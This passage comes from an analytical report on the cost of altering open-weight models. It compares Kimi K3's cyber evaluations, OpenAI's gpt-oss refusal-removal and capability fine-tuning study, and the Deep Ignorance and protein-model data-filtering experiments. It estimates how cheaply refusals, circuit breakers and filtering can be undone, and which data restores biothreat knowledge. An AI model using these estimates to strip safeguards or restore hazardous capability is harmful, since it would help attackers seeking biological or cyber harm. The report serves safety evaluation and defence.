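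Isaac and Gervais also trained the models on 240 examples of security work, which raised the average score to 0.87, with harmful compliance at 0.13. The gain of 41 points, compared with 4 from suppressing refusals, suggests that these models mainly lacked skill, or at least practice at this kind of task. The gain probably exaggerates how much skill they acquired, because automatic rules marked the answers and a trained model can learn what a good answer looks like. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the trained model passed two, while the original and the version with suppressed refusals each passed one.

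### Kimi K3: a willing model that falls short

The three studies so far used models that were small or old by 2026 standards, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is neither. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot published the weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 23 July and updated on 12 August.

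Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws or attack a simulated network, so no one would have had to pay to remove refusals for these tasks. The model may still refuse requests on other subjects.

The two institutes also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models they used for comparison. With refusals largely eliminated on both sides, the large difference in scores is mostly a difference in competence.

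| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Average score on the exploit test | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Most severe exploit outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The exploit test gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and records how far it gets with each. The most severe outcome lets an attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact percentages and reports a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such work until June 2026.

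The simulated network has about 20 machines, and attacking it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack once. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be.

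One success in ten is also an imprecise estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall ranking is based on the exploit test alone. Still, the difference between zero out of 41 and an average of 20 is too large to attribute to luck.

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. Anyone with enough processors can now run the model, which will attempt this work without any alteration. Removing refusals would not enable it to complete the other 11.5 steps.

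### When removal is the whole bill

Someone who wants answers that a model already knows only has to pay for removing its refusals. For example, editing the 70-billion-parameter Llama left its biology score at 82% and its trivia answers as good as before, and Volkov's cost for a model of that size was under $2.50. OpenAI found the same pattern in gpt-oss on a biology test where refusals had been lowering the score.

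Removing refusals from a weak model costs the same few dollars, but its answers are still poor. Training can improve them, though downloading a better model is often cheaper. Moving from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion-parameter one raises the biology score after refusal removal from 56% to 74%, without any training examples or subject expertise. The added cost is mostly hardware. Capability training becomes hard to avoid only when no published model is good enough, or when the good ones are too large for the person to run.

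Instead of training a model to be more capable, someone can also wait for a better open-weight release. The best open-weight model of June 2026 reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and a month later Kimi K3 reached step 17. UK AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its 2025 evaluations, and closer in its later measurements. Those later measurements cover frontier progress only up to February 2026, before the jumps that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so open-weight models could take longer to catch up next time.

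A developer can limit what a model can do once it no longer refuses by leaving dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Removing refusals would not restore the lost capability, because the model never learned the missing material. But nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures, and Moonshot says the filtered model still outperforms its predecessor on offensive tasks, so a person already using Kimi K3 for them would get a more capable model by downloading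 the new one.

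## OpenAI's gpt-oss: both modifications tested on one model

OpenAI made both modifications to gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. It removed the model's refusals, trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and ran the same tests on the versions. Wallace and colleagues' paper on this work is the most direct comparison available of what the two changes achieve, but it contains much less about what they cost.

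Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues thought an altered version should be measured, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. They asked whether an altered gpt-oss could reach "High", a level that OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set separately for each type of risk. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats. They also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. They left out a third type of risk, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

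### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget ("e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours"). This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train a finished one substantially further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

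The seven-figure sum is an assumption. Wallace and colleagues don't report what they spent or how many GPU-hours either modification took. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the study's methods at OpenAI's request, had asked the company to clarify its assumptions about computing, skill and data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company did so but postponed estimating the costs.

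"Seven figures" also covers a wide range. According to the model card, the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At $5 an hour, the rental price Young assumed for a newer processor, that would cost $10.5 million. At that price, $1 million would buy 200,000 hours, about a tenth of the original run, and just under $10 million would buy nearly all of it. At the top of the range, then, the main obstacle to training a similar model from scratch is the attacker's lack of expertise.

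Someone who copied the finished model would spend far less. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the same rental price, one processor costs about $3,600 a month, an eighth of the cost of the eight that a trillion-parameter model needs. OpenAI did not publish its altered versions, so nobody has been able to copy them.

### One training stage to remove the refusals

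Removing refusals took one additional training stage with mild tuning. The model then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and its scores held up on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used the same process to make refusal-free versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent, so gpt-oss probably needed little new development.

This agrees with what outsiders found when they altered Llama and other models, but it doesn't improve on their cost estimates. The researchers had no reason to look for the cheapest method, because they had OpenAI's infrastructure and mainly wanted to preserve the model's reasoning.

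The version without refusals also served as a control. Any difference between it and the released model comes from refusing, and any further difference in the specially trained versions comes from something else. METR recommended that OpenAI say which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of capability. In response, Wallace and colleagues published separate scores for a version in which they had changed only the refusals.

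### Training for biology

The biology training combined specialist material with practice at searching the web, which had raised scores on similar tests in OpenAI's earlier work. The specialist material included public sets of biology and chemistry questions and OpenAI's own collections, one of which it had built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The researchers also had another AI model insert errors into existing laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For the search practice, they used the data behind Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports.

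An outsider could download the public questions for free and generate error-finding exercises with any sufficiently capable model. The in-house collections and browsing data would be harder to replace. OpenAI already owned both, so even a full account of its spending on this project would have left out most of their cost.

In early experiments, the model trailed human experts furthest at debugging protocols, which means working out from a failed experiment what somebody did wrong. The error-finding exercises addressed this weakness. METR had recommended training data that more closely resembled the test of this skill, and it credits OpenAI with adding the exercises.

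The trained model still did worse than the experts at debugging. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, it averaged about the same as o3, a closed OpenAI model. It scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with browsing. On OpenAI's own four tests, it scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing per question by having the model answer a multiple-choice question many times and taking its most common choice, but this brought no further improvement.

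### What an expert-made test takes

Public tests cost little to use, but a model may have seen the answers during training or may find them online during the test. OpenAI therefore commissioned a new test of the debugging skill, TroubleshootingBench, based on material that was not on the internet.

Scientists with doctorates wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols that they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each protocol, they made up three errors and described how the experiment would turn out. They submitted more than 100 protocols and checked one another's work. OpenAI kept 52 of the protocols, which gave it 156 questions. As a human baseline, twelve other scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience answered one question per protocol. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores,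 36.4%, as the standard for the models.

Neither the paper nor the model card gives hours or pay for this work, so its cost can only be estimated roughly. If each of 100 protocols took four hours to write up with its questions, and each of the twelve testers spent fifteen minutes on each of 52 questions, the work would take 400 hours of writing and 156 hours of testing. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $56,000, or nearly $1,100 for each protocol kept, not counting recruitment or the quality check. About half of the writing would have gone into protocols that OpenAI discarded. The true figure could easily be half or double this, but it is thousands of times what Volkov paid to remove the refusals of an eight-billion-parameter model.

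An attacker could save this money by relying on public tests or not testing at all, but that would be risky. If about four in five specialists get no more than 36.4% of such questions right, a novice is unlikely to be able to tell the model's good advice from its bad advice by reading it.

OpenAI's other biology tests also needed experts. Nineteen scientists with doctorates set the human baseline for an older debugging test based on published protocols. For a set of long written questions about biological threats, the company wrote detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific and had a biosecurity expert check the AI model that applied them. A developer that tests a series of models can spread these costs over all of them, unlike someone altering a single model.

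### How much of the biology gain came from no longer refusing

Only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, the set of long written questions, drew many refusals. The released gpt-oss declined to answer those questions and scored 0. It answered the other three tests, which ask about harmless material, so they show what happens to a score when there are almost no refusals to remove.

Wallace and colleagues give most of their scores only in charts. The figures below come from an online summary of their paper that appears to be machine-written, so they are best read as approximate. For example, the trained model scores 1.2 points below o3 on the test of hands-on knowledge in the summary, but one point above it in the paper. All figures are percentages.

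| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Long written questions | Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | Debugging published protocols | Debugging unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browsing added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

The score on the long written questions rose by 71.5 points. Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of those points (87%), browsing for 4.4, and biology training for 4.6.

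The 87% depends on the order of the steps, though. If the researchers had added browsing and biology training before removing the refusals, the score would have stayed at or near 0 until the last step, and refusal removal would have produced the whole 71.5-point gain. Refusal removal by itself added 62.5 points, capability training by itself would have added nothing on this test, and the remaining 9 points required both.

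The score of 62.5% roughly reflects what the model could already do once it stopped refusing. Browsing and biology training together raised the score to 71.5%, a relative improvement of 14% for an attacker who has already removed the refusals. About half of that improvement came from browsing.

This reading assumes that removing refusals didn't also add to the model's knowledge of biology. The other three columns support that assumption, because the released model was already answering there and removing its refusals changed the scores by −1.0, −4.0 and +0.7 points.

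Those three columns also show how much the specialist material helped. Averaged over all four tests, browsing added 4.2 points and biology training about 2. The researchers made the error-finding exercises specifically to improve debugging, but scores on the two debugging tests rose by only 2.6 and 1.1 points. The first test has 108 questions, so 2.6 points is about three more right answers. Wallace and colleagues caution that some of their margins of error are several points wide, so a gain of this size may well be chance.

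The summary's figures for the SecureBio tests show no benefit from biology training, with three of the four scores falling slightly and one rising by 0.3 points. These figures are less certain, because the summary's virology scores don't match the lead over DeepSeek that the paper describes. The main finding doesn't depend on the summary, since Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that most of the biology model's improvement came from refusal removal and the browsing tool.

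Browsing is the cheaper part of the remaining gain. The released gpt-oss could already use a web browser, so an attacker might get some of the 4.2 points from browsing just by connecting the model to a search tool. The 2 points from biology training require specialist data. The seven-figure budget can't be divided by those 2 points to get a price per point, because nobody has reported that OpenAI spent that much.

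The high scores on the long written questions also probably reflect a marking scheme that favours a model that can write down many relevant facts. Before any biology training, gpt-oss without refusals scored about three times as high as human experts, who scored roughly 20%. But the experts did better at working out why an experiment had failed. On the published protocols, their median score was 42%, compared with about 28% for the fully trained model.

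An attacker could also choose other models. According to the summary, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored between 67% and 77% on the long written questions without browsing or further training, once the researchers had got around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues describe the trained gpt-oss as within noise of all three. On this test, the data and computing used to train gpt-oss after its refusals were removed produced a model about as good as one people could already download. On the unpublished protocols, the trained gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over the three, but so did the version OpenAI released.

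### Cybersecurity: no refusals to remove

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or decoding a message. An OpenAI specialist had sorted the challenges by difficulty. The training set included high-school and college-level challenges, and the researchers kept the professional ones for the final test.

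Challenges like these come from public competitions, so the data cost little to obtain, but they need preparation because many of the solutions are online and a model with web access could learn to look them up. Wallace and colleagues had o3 compile a list of sites with solutions, repeated this several times until the list seemed complete, and blocked every site on it.

The trained model did slightly better on the professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three points below o3. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next moves. No additional method raised the score by more than four points.

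Persistence can sometimes replace skill, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need. They fitted this formula to their results:

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so retries help less. The fitted curve reached 75% of the professional challenges after 367 attempts. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software on private machines, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably give the attacker away. The attacker would also have to repeat the attempts for every new target, whereas training only has to be done once.

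The hardest test required the model to carry out a whole attack in each of five small simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's paper says that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but its model card says that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

Removing refusals could not have helped in the cybersecurity tests, because the released gpt-oss never refused in them. Browsing, which had been very useful in biology, made almost no difference. In 74% of its attempts, the trained model didn't try to browse, and it found something helpful online in only 4%.

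Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general agentic skill, the ability to carry out long tasks with tools and without supervision. The model wasted time on slow operations, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in this skill before release, so the researchers weren't surprised that 264 puzzles added little.

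The model's tendency to give up too early is harder to fix on an attacker's budget than its missing facts in biology. An attacker can work out what data would supply missing facts, but has no similar guide to what would make the model persist. OpenAI's main training hadn't fixed the problem either, despite using far more computing and data. The attacker might have done better to wait for a stronger release, such as Kimi K3 a year later.

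### A developer judging its own release

OpenAI designed the study, ran most of the tests and used the results in deciding to publish its own model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither trained version had reached the High capability level. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it planned to release the model, so the outside review matters more than it would for an ordinary academic paper.

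METR reviewed the method using an early draft, details of the training data, and trial results from another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. METR judged that OpenAI carried out five of the urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers. The changes included new training data, the uncontaminated debugging test and the separate figures for refusals.

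OpenAI accepted only recommendations from METR that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its own account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says that it removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but that it didn't change its conclusions.

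OpenAI only partly met one of METR's urgent recommendations, which was to give clear criteria for High, such as the expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process to decide, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not disclose. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High.

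Being weaker than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was itself comfortably below High in biology, and METR describes it as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, all except debugging published protocols. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that the trained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but it gives much less support to the idea that there was a wide safety margin.

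The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, because Wallace and colleagues applied both modifications only to gpt-oss and tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without further training. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The bias makes gpt-oss look stronger against them than it would if an attacker had trained all four, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little. But the study gives no estimate of how much capability training would have improved the rivals, and one of them might have gained more than gpt-oss. The researchers also warn against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to High without any one release standing out.

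The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with a reworded conclusion. The 2025 abstract said the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, Wallace and colleagues say the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Outsiders would find it difficult to replicate the work exactly, because OpenAI has withheld the altered weights and some of the training data and describes the procedure only in outline.

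### Whether more effort would have bought more

A gain of 2 points from biology training could mean that such training yields little for the effort, or only that OpenAI's attempt was too small. Wallace and colleagues called it an attempt at the worst case, but they list several limitations that suggest a determined attacker could do better.

The researchers describe their data as relatively small and incomplete. For instance, the cybersecurity puzzles covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Good data for advanced skills needs careful selection by specialists, which is slow even for a company that can afford it. The software that connected the model to its tools was also basic, and earlier research had raised scores by dividing a task among several cooperating models. But most attackers would have worse training infrastructure than OpenAI, and many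 would have less money, so the study probably overstates what they could achieve.

The gains from further training also depend on the starting model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in reasoning and tool use, so the easy improvements had probably been made. The small Qwen models that Isaac and Gervais trained gained far more, but they started from a much lower level. An attacker who started with a less thoroughly trained model than gpt-oss might see larger gains and still end up with a weaker model.

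METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the study, or anyone who raised a model's dangerous capabilities by accident. It gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own business and then publishes the weights. The start-up would already have paid for the data, experts and testing, so a later attacker would get the benefit almost free.

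Major retraining of that kind could include further pretraining on large amounts of biological text, which Wallace and colleagues did not try. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers accept that restoring the missing documents might raise capability more than their own training did. They doubt that it would bring a quick improvement, because o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once both models had stopped refusing. But o4-mini is a different model, so the comparison can't show what gpt-oss would have learned from the missing documents.

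## The Deep Ignorance experiment: restoring biology knowledge left out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI trained several models of the same design from scratch, all much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology (biology that can be used to help or to harm). They then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject to see how quickly the knowledge came back.

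Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a selected mixture with more science and more examples of instructions with answers. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same total. The researchers skipped the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant and usually teaches it to refuse, so a low biology score means that the model lacks the knowledge, not that it is refusing to answer.

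### What the filter removed

The filter had two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. In the second, a small AI classifier checked whether each flagged document was about the unwanted subject.

The "strong" version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search flagged, about 34.5 million documents or 8.4% of the web text's documents. The "weak" version did the same with the web text but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it discarded 5% of the documents instead of 9.4%. Both removed far more than they needed to. Even the weak filter removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19 and a news report on oil prices.

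Filtering added less than 1% to the arithmetic of training a model, but its share of processor time appears larger. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one model. The count of operations excludes the word search, which runs on ordinary processors, and any time the H100s spent waiting. At $5 per GPU-hour, the filtering would cost about $14,400, though a developer can reuse the filtered text for any number of models.

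### Before fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Always choosing the longest answer on it scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien's team therefore removed 405 questions that three other AI models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the four options side by side. This version calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice.

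| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The strong filter brought the model down to the level of guessing on the harder version, but removed only about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice version. The remaining lead may come partly from general biology knowledge and partly from skill at spotting likely answers. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about 2 points each, so the filtered models' lower scores were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the format. Neither filter noticeably harmed performance elsewhere.

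### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles a model's internal processing whenever the unwanted subject comes up. At first it worked about as well as filtering, with slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice test and slightly higher scores on the other test.

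The researchers further trained both the filtered models and the models with circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain almost nothing about the missing subject. The filtered models' biology scores did not change. The models with circuit breaking soon recovered theirs, even though the articles could hardly have taught them the answers. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights and blocked access to it, much as refusal training does. In the terms that Donoway and colleagues use, that knowledge only has to be elicited, while the filtered models have to be taught it.

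In the main test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the missing subject, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training longest, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training. In earlier research, further training had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

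Filtering gave no comparable protection against a change in behavior, as expected from Casper and colleagues' review. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on harmful requests, the unfiltered model scored 0.54 to 0.55 on a measure of useful compliance, and the filtered model scored 0.56 to 0.57. The biology results are therefore evidence of the cost of adding capability, but they provide little evidence of the cost of removing refusals.

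### Resistance or recovery

O'Brien and colleagues write that their filtered models "resist up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens of adversarial fine-tuning". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fine-tuning as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, which turns a success for the defender into a success for the attacker.

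The published numbers don't settle which account is right, because *Deep Ignorance* plots the scores during fine-tuning as curves without stating the final values. The two accounts may also rest on different comparisons. Fine-tuning could raise a filtered model's score to 36.3%, the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, and by that measure the filter's effect would be gone. But the filtered model would still be a worse starting point if the same fine-tuning raised the unfiltered model's score above 36.3%.

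The run cost the same whether it restored all the missing knowledge or only part of it. If it fell short, somebody could train for longer, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. They say 10,000 steps is not a very large amount in absolute terms. A run ten times as long would still cost hundreds of dollars. The experiment doesn't show whether more passes over the same papers would keep helping, because the researchers stopped after two.

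*Deep Ignorance* attributes the filtered models' slower learning to the missing knowledge, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that this is the whole explanation.

### About ten hours on one processor

The usual formula gives the computing needed for the fine-tuning:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

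That is 12.6 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 would take 3.5 hours at its top speed, or ten hours at a more realistic 35% utilisation.

The researchers' own records roughly agree. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in the first, longer version of their paper that "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or about 34 GPU-hours. They had just described four fine-tuning runs, so the figure could cover all four or only one. Maiwald and colleagues interpret it as covering all four and estimate that a single full run takes close to 10 GPU-hours, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. If the figure covers only one run, that run costs about $170 at the same rate.

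Their reading is probably right. In the original training, the team's software performed about 8.3 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory. The processors averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With the same software and speed, the fine-tuning would take 8.7 GPU-hours, very close to a quarter of 34.

The original training of one model used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack and took some 15,600 GPU-hours. At $5 an hour, that comes to $78,000, about 1,600 times the cost of a $50 attack run, so an attacker has to repeat very little of the original effort. Filtering itself costs the developer far less than $78,000, because the model would have needed training anyway.

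The two modifications can also be compared on models of nearly the same size. Volkov removed the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter Llama for under $0.50. Fine-tuning the 6.9-billion-parameter model on the missing biology cost about a hundred times as much, with a less certain result, but neither sum would stop anyone. Filtering would also not have raised the price much over that of undoing a safeguard added after training, which would be $1.50 at the same cost per step if the safeguard failed within 300 steps.

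Training a model ten times as large on the same 305 million tokens would cost about $500. These experiments did not test whether a larger model would need more or fewer tokens, because all the models were the same size.

### The papers somebody had already collected

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that a lack of computing power would hold an attacker back. They argue that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, software and skill to run many more. They think good training data is the more likely bottleneck, and they did not have to pay for any in their experiment.

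The fine-tuning data came from an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers. WMDP's creators had assembled it, with help from experts, for research on making models forget hazardous subjects. People have to register or apply for access. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That sum also covers other subjects and the exam questions, so the biology papers' share is unknown. Even a tenth of the total would be 400 times the cost of the computing.

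These papers were also unusually well suited to the test, because WMDP's biology questions were based on papers in the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues had also drawn the filter's word list from it. This probably made the filter better at removing what WMDP asks about, and it certainly gave the attacker excellent training material. A real attacker would have neither the test questions nor a list of the papers behind them.

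In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on the 80,000 filtered-out documents that the classifier rated most relevant. This raised the biology scores less than training on the same number of tokens from the papers, especially on the harder version of the test. They expect that the difference would shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed, but they have not released those documents.

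O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting the data from scratch could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a specialist spent two minutes deciding whether to include each of 24,453 papers, the work would take 815 hours and cost about $82,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for scientists. That is more than 1,600 times the cost of the computing. Software could lower the figure by doing some of the sorting, but the work would still need someone who knows the field well enough to judge the selection.

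That estimate assumes that the knowledge is already in published papers. If specialists had to write the material themselves, at four hours a document, the same number of documents would cost nearly $10 million. A smaller number of well-chosen documents might be enough, but nobody knows how many. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the results of training on it. They add that the expertise needed for truly hazardous material may be much harder to obtain than that needed for a fairly harmless substitute such as WMDP.

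The $50 estimate is correct for the step it describes but misleading as the price of a capability. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge this in the footnote that gives the estimate, which assumes a suitable dataset and notes that some actors can't yet fine-tune a language model. Of the six costs listed at the start, the $50 covers only computing. WMDP supplied the data, subject expertise and testing for free, and a professional research team supplied the machine-learning skill.

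### Handing the model the document

Someone who has the right papers may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of one paper, and tested the filtered models with and without the abstract. The models did well when given the abstract. Filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of the weights, but the model can still understand text that the user supplies.

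This requires only finding the document, so for a single question it takes less work than any fine-tuning. But it may not help the user much because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the document can also read it. Training would be worth the effort only if the user needed the model to combine facts from many papers, or didn't know which paper to look for.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave limited protection. Models with both defences did not answer well even when given the abstract, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the source text.

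The researchers also tried teaching the model false information. They had an AI model rewrite the biology papers with errors, and included the results in the final part of training. They found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering, and it often raised the biology scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing. *DETER* (2026) reports more success from combining filtering with a method that actively suppresses learning about the subject throughout pretraining. This made the subject substantially harder to relearn than filtering alone did, with limited damage to other abilities. If that result holds up in large models, the computing needed to restore the knowledge would cost more than $50, though an attacker would still have to find the data first.

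### A weak model and a test of facts

The filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the full biology benchmark, and spent the rest of their computing budget on the filtering experiments. The model finished at 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, scored 72%. On the harder version of the test, filtering lowered the score by 12 percentage points. A commercial model would have more knowledge to lose and might therefore need to relearn more.

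Larger models may depend more on the filtered documents. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering had a stronger effect on larger language models. The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters in one study and 5 billion in the other, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K3. In any case, a person who wanted a small model that scores well on this benchmark could download Llama 3.1 8B instead of spending $50 to fine-tune a model on the papers.

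Like the Safety Gap study, this experiment measured factual knowledge, not practical skill. The models could not use tools, look at images or hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a model fine-tuned on papers could work out why an experiment had failed. Such a model might regain the facts and still be weak at this, as gpt-oss was in OpenAI's tests.

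## Protein models: restoring removed virus data at five model sizes

The Deep Ignorance experiment used only one size of model. Maiwald and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge costs more to restore in a larger model. They used protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences as a text model learns patterns in words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the twenty standard kinds as a letter. During training, the model predicts hidden letters in a sequence from the visible ones. To do this well, it has to learn regularities in how proteins are built, which researchers use to predict a protein's shape or the effect of changing one letter.

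Developers typically publish the weights of protein models. These models have no refusals to remove, because they complete sequences rather than answer requests. The usual safeguard is to leave viral data out of training, so anyone who wants the missing ability has to pay for capability training.

### Five sizes, with and without viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They trained each size on about 315 billion tokens, once with a full public collection of proteins and again with viral proteins removed. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins and took out 4.8% of the collection.

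They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. A model counted as recovered at the first check where its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for the broadest filter. The second column compares the typical probabilities that the filtered and unfiltered models gave to the correct amino acid in viral proteins before fine-tuning.

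| Parameters | Filtered model's probability for the correct amino acid | Computing to recover, exaFLOPs | Cost at $4 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.6% lower | under 0.04 | under $0.14 |
| 35 million | 2% lower | under 0.04 | under $0.14 |
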